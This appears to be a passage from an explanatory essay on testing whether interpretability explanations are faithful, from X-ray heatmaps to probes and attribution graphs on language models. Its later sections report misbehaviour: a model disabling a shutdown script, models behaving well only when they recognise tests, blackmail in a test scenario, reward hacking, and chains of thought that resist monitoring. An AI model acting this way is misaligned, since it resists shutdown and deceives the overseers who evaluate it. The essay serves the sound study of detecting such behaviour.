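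To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the markers for left and right, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by almost 300, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies them by about a million.

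Changing any part of an image might affect the output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the marker lowered the odds for the positive image more than any random swap did, and only four random swaps raised the odds for the negative image more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds more than almost all random swaps did. These edits show that the features can have a large effect, but not how often they determined a diagnosis.

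The team also trained a second type of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the markers and edges of the images, but it also changed the lungs in ways that matched real signs of the disease. The altered images usually fooled the original networks. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers audited hundreds of networks and found that a network's design mattered much less than the data.

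In both X-ray studies, accuracy fell in a test at another hospital, and detecting this drop did not require a heatmap. But DeGrave and colleagues point out that such a test misses shortcuts that also work at the new hospital. For example, a network might use the patient's sex if men are more likely to test positive at both hospitals. Heatmaps can suggest shortcuts to check even where accuracy stays high.

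### Written words in CLIP

Newer models also use text in images. PubMedCLIP is a medical version of CLIP, a model that compares images with text. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), researchers at the Berlin institute BIFOLD report that PubMedCLIP usually recognises when two lung X-rays are similar, but largely because the images share written annotations.

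In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) had already made a related discovery about single neurons in the original CLIP. Using feature visualisations and top-activating examples, they found neurons that respond to a photograph of something, a drawing of it and its written name. One neuron responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs.

Visualisations of CLIP's neurons suggested that the model might confuse a word with the thing it names. When researchers placed dollar signs over a photograph of a dog, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7 per cent confidence. These tests show that writing can override the object in the picture, but showing that a particular neuron causes the error would require changing that neuron's activation.

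### The searches that nobody publishes

These cases show that a visual explanation can reveal a real flaw, but not how often it does, because engineers who see nothing unusual in their heatmaps rarely write a paper about it. Suppose 1,000 teams check their networks with heatmaps and ten find a flaw. The heatmaps worked very well if only 12 of the networks had a flaw, but they missed 95 per cent of the flawed networks if 200 did. The published cases would look the same either way. Experiments with planted flaws avoid this problem because the researchers know how many flaws there are to find.

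The choice of visualisation method can also determine whether researchers discover what a network has learned. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied networks learning to play Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Good players dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. As the networks learned this strategy, LRP heatmaps increasingly highlighted the tunnel, but plain gradient maps never did.

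### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Researchers have also tested heatmaps on large sets of X-rays without picking out only the successes. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps from seven methods with outlines that radiologists drew around ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to measure how closely experts agree.

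The main measure was intersection over union, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a radiologist outlines 4 squares and a heatmap highlights 12 squares that include those 4, the score is 4/12, or 0.33. A second measure, the hit rate, is how often the heatmap's highest point lies inside the radiologist's outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average it scored roughly a quarter lower than the second group of radiologists on overlap and 29 per cent lower on hits. It fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. However, it beat them on overlap for collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces.

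The networks were very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969. Yet Grad-CAM's overlap with the radiologists' outlines of these devices was only 0.163, and its highest point was on the device in 36 per cent of cases. Grad-CAM may be too coarse to trace a thin tube, or the networks may recognise the devices from something near them. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the network or the heatmap may cause a poor score.

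Overlap therefore measures agreement with the expert, not faithfulness to the network. Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that shows the difference. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a drain, so many X-rays of the condition also show a drain, and a network might learn to detect that instead. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the drain and score close to zero against a radiologist's outline of the trapped air. A heatmap that always highlighted the edge of the lung would score better, even if it had nothing to do with the network. Poolpol and colleagues warn in their breast MRI study that a heatmap can also cover a lesion for reasons unrelated to the network's evidence.

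Good overlap is still useful for some purposes. A doctor who wants help finding a small lung lesion needs a tool that shows where it is, and does not necessarily need to know how the network reached its diagnosis. But a network trained on outlines can do that job directly. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) compared saliency methods with networks trained for the task. Eight saliency methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224 for how well they located pneumothorax, while a network trained to outline it scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the methods scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network trained to locate it scored 0.596.

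Arun and colleagues also ran tests that do not depend on a radiologist's opinion. When they randomised the network's weights, the heatmaps from five of the eight methods changed too little to pass the test on pneumothorax images, and two methods failed it on pneumonia images. They also checked whether heatmaps stayed similar when they retrained the same type of network or used a different type. Most methods were less consistent than the networks trained to locate the disease. Every method failed at least one test. Differences between training runs are a problem for a hospital that updates its software and expects the highlights to keep their meaning. They do not prove that either heatmap is wrong, because the two networks may use different evidence.

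A removal-type test gives another reason not to trust a heatmap just because it looks tidy. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measured how strongly a network predicted the class when given only the highlighted parts of a chest X-ray. Random selections scored 0.683, higher than Grad-CAM (0.594) and XRAI (0.610), which highlights whole regions, although both methods had produced more focused heatmaps. Guided integrated gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, scored 0.735. The paper advises caution with this measure, and random selections may do well because they reveal a little of every part of the image.

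### Doctors who see the heatmaps

A heatmap could still help a doctor notice that a network is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by asking 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Some then saw predictions from a standard model, and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

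| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models did serious harm, and the heatmaps did little to prevent it. The difference of about two points between the biased conditions with and without heatmaps was not statistically significant. The heatmaps for the biased models often highlighted parts of the X-ray that had no bearing on the diagnosis, which could have warned clinicians who knew how to interpret them.

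Marking a location can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, showed chest X-rays and AI advice to 220 physicians. Some saw the suspicious region marked on the X-ray, and others saw similar images from earlier cases. Physicians who saw marked regions were right more often than the others when the advice was correct (92.8 against 85.3 per cent), but slightly less often when it was wrong (23.6 against 26.1 per cent). The marked regions were not saliency maps of a real network, so the study tested only how physicians respond to a highlighted location.

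More detailed explanations may work better. In a 2025 study by Chanda and colleagues, 76 dermatologists used an AI system that marked regions of a skin lesion and also named the features it had found there, which an ordinary heatmap does not do. They were 2.8 percentage points more accurate than with a system that gave only a diagnosis. However, the study does not show whether the named features determined the system's diagnosis.

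Regulators have so far addressed visual explanations through general rules on transparency. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask for clear information about a device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic (how it reached a result). The principles contain no test of whether a heatmap reflects that logic, so a manufacturer cannot use them to show that its heatmaps do.

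## Results reported by teams that study language models

Heatmaps of X-rays compete with networks that someone could train directly to locate a disease. Tools that show what happens inside a language model also have simple rivals. An investigator can question the model, read the reasoning it writes out before it answers (its chain of thought), or train a linear probe. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. If $a$ is the activation vector at some layer, the probe computes

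$$s = w \cdot a + b$$

and a high $s$ means that the property in question is probably present. Labelled examples determine $w$ and $b$. A probe can also read the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of $a$. If it uses only a few of them, a person can look up what each one responds to, whereas the thousands of weights in an ordinary probe mean little to a reader.

### Detecting harmful requests

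In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a probe that uses only a few readable features is also more reliable than an ordinary probe. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up accidental traces of how the training data was collected. The team expected a probe with only a few features to rely on the main concepts and so work better on unfamiliar text.

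The task was to detect whether a user of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, was asking for something harmful. The team took harmful and harmless prompts from two public collections. They added jailbreaks, texts designed to get around the model's safeguards, to some of the harmful prompts, which still counted as harmful. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in the text. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and innocent instructions.

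The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using the single best SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 features, an SAE probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

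Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing a reconstruction only on familiar prompts can therefore miss most of the loss.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on a wide variety of datasets and under difficult conditions. SAE probes did not consistently beat simple alternatives. According to Smith and colleagues, they had an advantage only when many of the training labels were wrong, and perhaps when there were few examples. Some early successes disappeared when the comparison became fairer. For example, SAE probes improved when they used a whole text instead of one token, but they lost most of their advantage when ordinary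 probes did the same.

### Whether the task was a fair one

Marks, an Anthropic researcher, replied to the Google DeepMind study that even a perfect SAE might fail its test. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few human concepts, and they might not, however well an SAE separates those concepts. He thinks a fairer test would let a person use the feature labels, for instance to exclude features unrelated to the task.

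Marks gives the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies but partly relies on their gender. Someone who recognises the gender features can switch them off without collecting new biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also works well. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, but he still expects the approach to help where no such shortcut exists.

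A reader of the study pointed out that Gemma may also represent harm differently from how the labels define it. A linear probe can fit the labels by combining many directions, while a feature that exactly matches Gemma's representation would score lower. Predicting whether Gemma will refuse a request would be a better test of such a feature. The task also couldn't show an advantage for SAEs, because no method can noticeably improve on a score of 0.999.

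Smith and colleagues agree that one failure proves little. They gave research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority because other teams had also reported poor results when using them to make models forget information or to steer their behaviour, and because most clear successes came from narrow or contrived tasks. They argue that if SAEs were a great advance, it would be easier to find uses where they beat simpler methods. Their conclusion is about current SAEs, and they can't tell whether the features were bad or whether "harmful intent" is not a combination of a few concepts in the model.

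### Finding things nobody was looking for

Before comparing the probes, Smith and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a flaw in the data. One of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a linear probe might have scored well by detecting punctuation and then failed on unfamiliar prompts. The team removed this difference and several others in formatting, which helped the linear probe too.

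Researchers can also find such flaws without training an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues obtained similar results with an ordinary probe, though this method still requires someone to read the texts that activate the probe most.

Searching through features also depends on their labels, which are unreliable in ways that an average score can hide. Suppose 9,000 features of an SAE each respond to one pair of words and have perfect labels, while 1,000 others are active on every token and follow no describable pattern. The average score is 0.9, but a researcher looking at the features active on a given word sees about 1,000 unreadable ones and at most one readable one. Smith and colleagues describe an SAE of this kind and recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

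Language models usually write and score the feature labels, and there is no list of correct labels to compare them with. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a display that helps people find bad labels. It compares labels from three separate procedures, assuming that labels they agree on are more likely to be right, and uses three different scores as a further check. A low score can mean that the label is wrong or that the feature has no clear meaning. Sometimes two features each respond to an arbitrary half of the vocabulary of mathematics, and people notice the problem only when they compare the two. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is a weak check because all the procedures may share the same bias.

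### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic researchers presented a way to draw the connections between active features, which a list of those features does not show, in *Circuit Tracing*. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder uses a few active features to predict the output of the model's MLP blocks. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, most of whose parts a person can try to label.

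The replacement model is not accurate enough by itself. In an 18-layer research model, even the best version chose the same next token as the original only about half of the time. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that supply whatever the transcoder got wrong, and they copy the attention patterns from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original output for that prompt. Apart from a constant, the input to a feature $t$ is now a simple sum:

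$$z_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly it feeds into $t$. The words of the prompt and the error terms are added to the sum in the same way. Each term in the sum becomes an arrow in the graph. If a feature's input of 6 consists of 3 from an earlier feature, 1 from a word in the prompt and 2 from an error term, the graph does not explain the third that comes from the error term.

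A complete graph has far too many arrows to read. A program removes the features and arrows that contribute least to the output, whether directly or through other features, and the researchers group similar features by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis, which they test by changing the features' activations in the original model.

In one case, Claude had to continue a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". This is strong evidence that Claude had prepared the rhyme in advance, because the researchers made each change several words before the rhyme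 appeared, and Claude adapted the rest of the line to suit the new ending.

Another graph showed how Claude adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was between 88 and 97, while another determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ended in 5. Only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, with a carried 1, which was not the method shown in the graph.

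The researchers said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The graphs copy the model's attention patterns, so they cannot show why a head attended to one word and not another. Important steps may also lie in the error terms, which the graphs leave unexplained. Each graph covers a single prompt, so the "rabbit" graph alone does not establish that Claude plans its rhymes in other poems.

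### Understanding or measurable results

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations with a given number of active features. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described this as a mistake. Nobody knew what a lower but nonzero reconstruction error would allow a researcher to do. The team felt it had learned far more from trying SAEs on concrete tasks.

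It now recommends starting from a safety goal and choosing a measurable "proxy task" that stands in for it. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task can be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. The task can also be about understanding, such as finding a small change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving its user. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

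One team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The model was solving mathematics problems and had learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by two incompatible instructions. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. They did not need to look at its activations. The same change did not always work for some of OpenAI's coding models, so the diagnosis may not apply to them.

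A proxy task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the older aim of understanding a network completely. Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, compares simpler methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will stop working.

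Gao also disputes that this research lacks clear measures of progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its label, or switch off everything outside a circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every current method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, which leaves plenty of room for progress. As evidence of improvement, he cites the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John. That circuit included more than two dozen whole attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

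However, those smaller circuits come from models that his team trained from scratch to have few connections. The result shows that a network can be made easier to understand, but not that anyone can understand an existing one as well. If Cammarata is right that ordinary networks are already readable, the older aim would be more realistic.

One reply to Gao's essay argues that complete understanding of a large model is impossible because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering even one narrow question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disabled component, makes even approximate answers difficult.

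Other critics worry about the effect on science. One, commenting on Google DeepMind's essay, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict a theory's practical benefits before inventing it. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and wants some people to continue it, but thinks curiosity already attracts more researchers to such work than its value justifies. The team suggests exploring freely for about two weeks and then looking for a prediction that could fail.

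*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI systems that specialise in interpreting other models. Such an interpreter could handle more detail than a person can, but people would need a way to check its answers.

### Evidence about released models

Several laboratories have used internal readings to assess their own models, which is closer to practical use than a benchmark. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

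Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore made a steering vector from a pair of prompts that differed in whether the situation seemed to be a test. Subtracting this vector $v$ from the model's activations,

$$a' = a - c\,v$$

with $c$ as the strength of the change, made the model less aware of being tested. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The tests alone had given no sign of this. The vector came from just two prompts, and SAEs did no better.

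But the vector might contain something besides awareness of tests. If it also contained a tendency to behave well, subtracting it would create the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely here but lists it as a risk to check for. The choice of vector also mattered, because several others stopped Claude from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it more likely to commit blackmail in the test scenario. The 8 per cent is therefore good evidence that the original result was too reassuring, but it does not measure how often Claude would misbehave in real use.

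In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a tool that describes activations in words. They trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into text, and another to recover the vector from the text alone. A description scores better the closer the recovered vector is to the original. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

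This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so two copies of a model could in principle agree on a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed the audit's findings with independent methods, which makes these cases convincing. In Karvonen and colleagues' study of unexpected answers, however, a tool of this type did not help an agent predict what would change a model's behaviour.

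A model trained to forget a fact can give the same wrong answer whether it has lost the fact or still stores it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined neurons in publicly available models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They also found that neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on such examples.

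These reports, like the published heatmap cases, do not show how often internal readings reveal something new, because their authors chose which cases to describe. The laboratories are nevertheless relying more on such readings. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned intentions that a model does not express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that reading a model's chain of thought, which was enough for Gemini's shutdown problem, may become less informative with newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's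 chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

For routine monitoring, companies are using simple probes, which outperformed SAEs in Google DeepMind's study. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by AI reviewers, automated investigations and people. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in such results. Such a probe can alert people in time to intervene, but investigators still have to find out why the model cheated.

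## How to judge whether an explanation is faithful

No single test can show that an explanation is faithful, but an investigator can combine several. The investigator first states a claim that could turn out false and decides what kind of evidence it needs. The next steps are to repeat the analysis on a case where there is nothing to find, intervene, look for rival explanations, and try new inputs. Finally, the investigator reports how far the result applies.

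Suppose a network labels chest X-rays positive or negative for pneumonia. On a positive image, a heatmap marks a hospital's tag in the corner. An auditor wants to know whether the tag explains the result.

### State a claim that could be false

The claim "the network looks at the tag" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field has relied too much on such intuitions. They recommend being more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it seems.

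A hypothesis about a network can be strengthened step by step, as with neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are "the foundation" of a network can't be tested, because it is unclear what would count against it. The prediction that selective neurons exist is testable but weak, because they could exist without the network needing them. A better hypothesis is that disabling them lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts that accuracy falls most on images that contain the feature, and falls further the more selective the disabled neuron is. It should also be tested against the rival hypothesis that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, in which case disabling those directions should lower accuracy more than disabling single neurons.

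The heatmap of the X-ray suggests two testable claims. One is that the tag is sufficient, meaning that it can produce a positive result by itself. The other is that the tag is necessary, meaning that the result would be negative without it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that tests of these two claims can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the network gives one image a 0.9 probability of pneumonia. One explanation marks the tag and another marks a shadow on the lung:

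| Marked part | Probability without it | Probability with nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Shadow | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The shadow is the better explanation if the test removes the marked part, and the tag is better if the test keeps only the marked part. After analysing eight published measures of faithfulness, Shanklin and colleagues conclude that such measures mostly disagree because they test different claims, and that the choice of measure should depend on the explanation's purpose. An auditor worried about false alarms at hospitals that use tags needs to know whether the tag is sufficient, while a doctor asking whether one patient's result depends on the tag needs to know whether it is necessary.

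### Match the evidence to the claim

The ladder of evidence that Joshi and colleagues use has three rungs. For the tag, they look like this:

| Rung | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Images with the tag get positive results more often | Counts from past images |
| Intervention | Adding the tag makes positive results more common | Results before and after someone adds the tag |
| Counterfactual | This patient's result would have been negative without the tag | This patient's image without the tag, and a decision about what else stays the same |

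Counts alone are ambiguous because the hospital whose images carry the tag may treat sicker patients. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) compares sufficiency to precision, here the share of tagged images with a positive result, and necessity to recall, the share of positive results with a tag. An auditor who calculates these shares from an archive measures only associations. Recall could be 100 per cent because every positive image in the archive has a tag, even if removing the tags would change hardly any results.

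Counterfactual claims are the hardest to support. The auditor can erase only the tag from one patient's image and run the network again. This shows what the network would have answered for the edited image, but not what it would have answered if the patient had gone to another hospital, which might have used a different scanner and positioned the patient differently.

Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence allows. Joshi and colleagues used a language model, with some human checking, to compare wording and evidence for claims in 50 papers about the internal workings of models. In 53.5 per cent of 185 claims, the wording could imply a stronger kind of evidence than the method had produced. For instance, researchers might write that a model "encodes" a concept because a probe can detect it. The percentage is rough, since seven language models that classified the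 claims with a fixed prompt gave figures from 34 to 66 per cent. The study also counted "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, although some researchers may simply mean the circuit they found.

### Run the analysis where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. With 200 independent tests and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about ten will come out positive even if there is no real effect.

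*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a version of BERT whose weights are random. The network's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews appeared to encode whether each sentence was positive or negative. Some components of the activations correlated with the sentiment, and a simple probe predicted it better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, but it does not show that the network has learned anything about sentiment, because random weights do not erase information about the words.

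The paper proposes a test that compares the trained network with $B$ random ones. The investigator applies the same method to all of them and gives each explanation a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. If $T$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ the score of random network $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network scores as high as the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

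*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to the trained BERT, using 100 random versions and 1,000 sentences, and the sentiment result largely disappears. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but they don't differ significantly from probes on the random networks on any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers pass the test. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it was already present in the words.

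A third experiment shows a clearer effect of training. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. The baseline kept the learned token vectors and randomised the later layers. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training added something beyond what the token vectors contained.

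The right null baseline depends on the claim. Randomising a network's weights, as in the saliency map tests, helps to show whether an explanation reflects training. This is less useful for the X-ray auditor, who suspects that a trained network has learned the wrong thing. A blank patch the same size as the tag is a better baseline, because it shows how often covering that corner changes the result, whatever the patch contains.

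A null baseline does not catch every kind of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four:

| Failure | Example with the tag | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The auditor tests ten images, and most happen to be unusually sensitive to the tag | More images, margins of error, corrections for repeated testing |
| Misspecification | The tag matters only on images from one scanner, so no statement about the tag alone fits well | Measure how much the explanation gets wrong, and allow more complex explanations |
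| Non-identifiability | "The tag" and "any white writing" fit all the results so far | Interventions for which the two explanations predict different results |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The auditor finds a correlation and reports a cause | A suitable null baseline, and evidence from the right rung |

### Intervene and include a control

Interventions are the most direct test of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires attribution scores to predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and requires the interventions to produce inputs or activations that training has prepared the model to handle. Pasting a tag onto an X-ray is a reasonable way to meet the second requirement if the training images included both tagged and untagged X-rays. When the auditor removes a tag, the choice of replacement matters more, because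 the replacement may itself affect the network's output.

Suppose the auditor gets these results:

| Change | Images | Results that change |
|---|---|---|
| Paste the tag on untagged negative images | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| Paste a blank patch on the same images | 200 | 12 (6%) |
| Remove the tag from tagged positive images | 100 | 20 (20%) |

The first two rows concern sufficiency. The auditor uses negative images because the tag's effect cannot be seen in an image that is already positive. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) includes the same condition in its definition. Even if all 12 images that changed with the blank patch also changed with the tag, another 138, or 69 per cent, changed only with the tag, so covering the corner explains little of the effect.

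*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) proposes measuring a feature's necessity as the share of cases in which changing only that feature changes the output. By this measure, used in the third row, the tag was necessary for at most about a fifth of the positive results. The true share may be lower because the test has no control, and some of the 20 changes may have come from the editing itself. Editing an equally large area elsewhere in the same images would show how many did.

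Chance cannot explain the contrast. The usual 95 per cent margin for a share $p$ of $n$ images is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 6 percentage points for the pasted tags and 8 for the removed ones.

The tag is therefore often sufficient for a positive result but seldom necessary. The heatmap correctly showed that the tag influences the network, but it was an incomplete explanation, because most tagged positive images contained something else that was enough to keep the result positive. An auditor who had only removed tags might have concluded that they hardly matter, since 80 per cent of the results stayed the same. But adding a tag turned three quarters of the negative images positive, so the network could raise many false alarms at a hospital that uses the tag.

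*Beyond Sufficiency* also defines a joint measure, the probability that the marked part of an input is both sufficient and necessary for the same prediction. For the tagged positive images, this probability cannot exceed 20 per cent, because only 20 of the 100 results changed when the tag was removed. To find the exact value, the auditor would also have to test how the network classifies each of these images when only the tag is left.

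### Look for rival explanations

The blank patch rules out one rival explanation, but the network might still respond to any writing or to any small bright object with sharp edges. To test for this, the auditor can paste in another hospital's tag, the same tag with its letters scrambled, or a plain white rectangle. If the other hospital's tag has the same effect, the network has not learned to recognise this hospital's tag specifically.

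The 80 images that stayed positive may have done so because the network found signs of pneumonia in them, or because it recognised the hospital in some other way. In the study of pneumonia networks at several hospitals, most regions of an image were enough to identify where it came from. Removing a tag leaves those other traces in place, so the 80 unchanged results are not evidence that the network diagnoses pneumonia properly. Removing tags from images of patients known to be healthy would be more informative. If many of those images stay positive, the network is probably using another shortcut.

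*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the problem of rival explanations to two sources. In underspecification, the limited observations fit many possible explanations, and the main remedy is to consider only certain kinds of explanation. In overdetermination, the network has several pathways that each suffice, as with the rival circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, and the remedy is more targeted interventions. The 80 X-rays are a case of overdetermination, because the tag and some other evidence could each produce the positive result. If the auditor cannot identify the other evidence, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that remain possible instead of picking one.

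### Test on new inputs

An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it. According to *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022), if a property justifies one prediction, the model should classify other inputs with that property the same way. The auditor could predict that the tag will change at least 60 per cent of negative results at a third hospital. If it changes only 10 per cent, the explanation depends on something about the original images.

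New inputs can also separate two meanings that always occur together in the old ones. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could therefore stand for "doctor" or for "male". In the first case, the model would be inferring gender from a profession, which is a bias, while the second would be harmless. Both readings fit the training data, but testing the neuron on sentences about male nurses and female doctors can show which is right.

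This happens with real models too. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers identified a feature for refusing requests in chat-formatted text, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

### Report the scope

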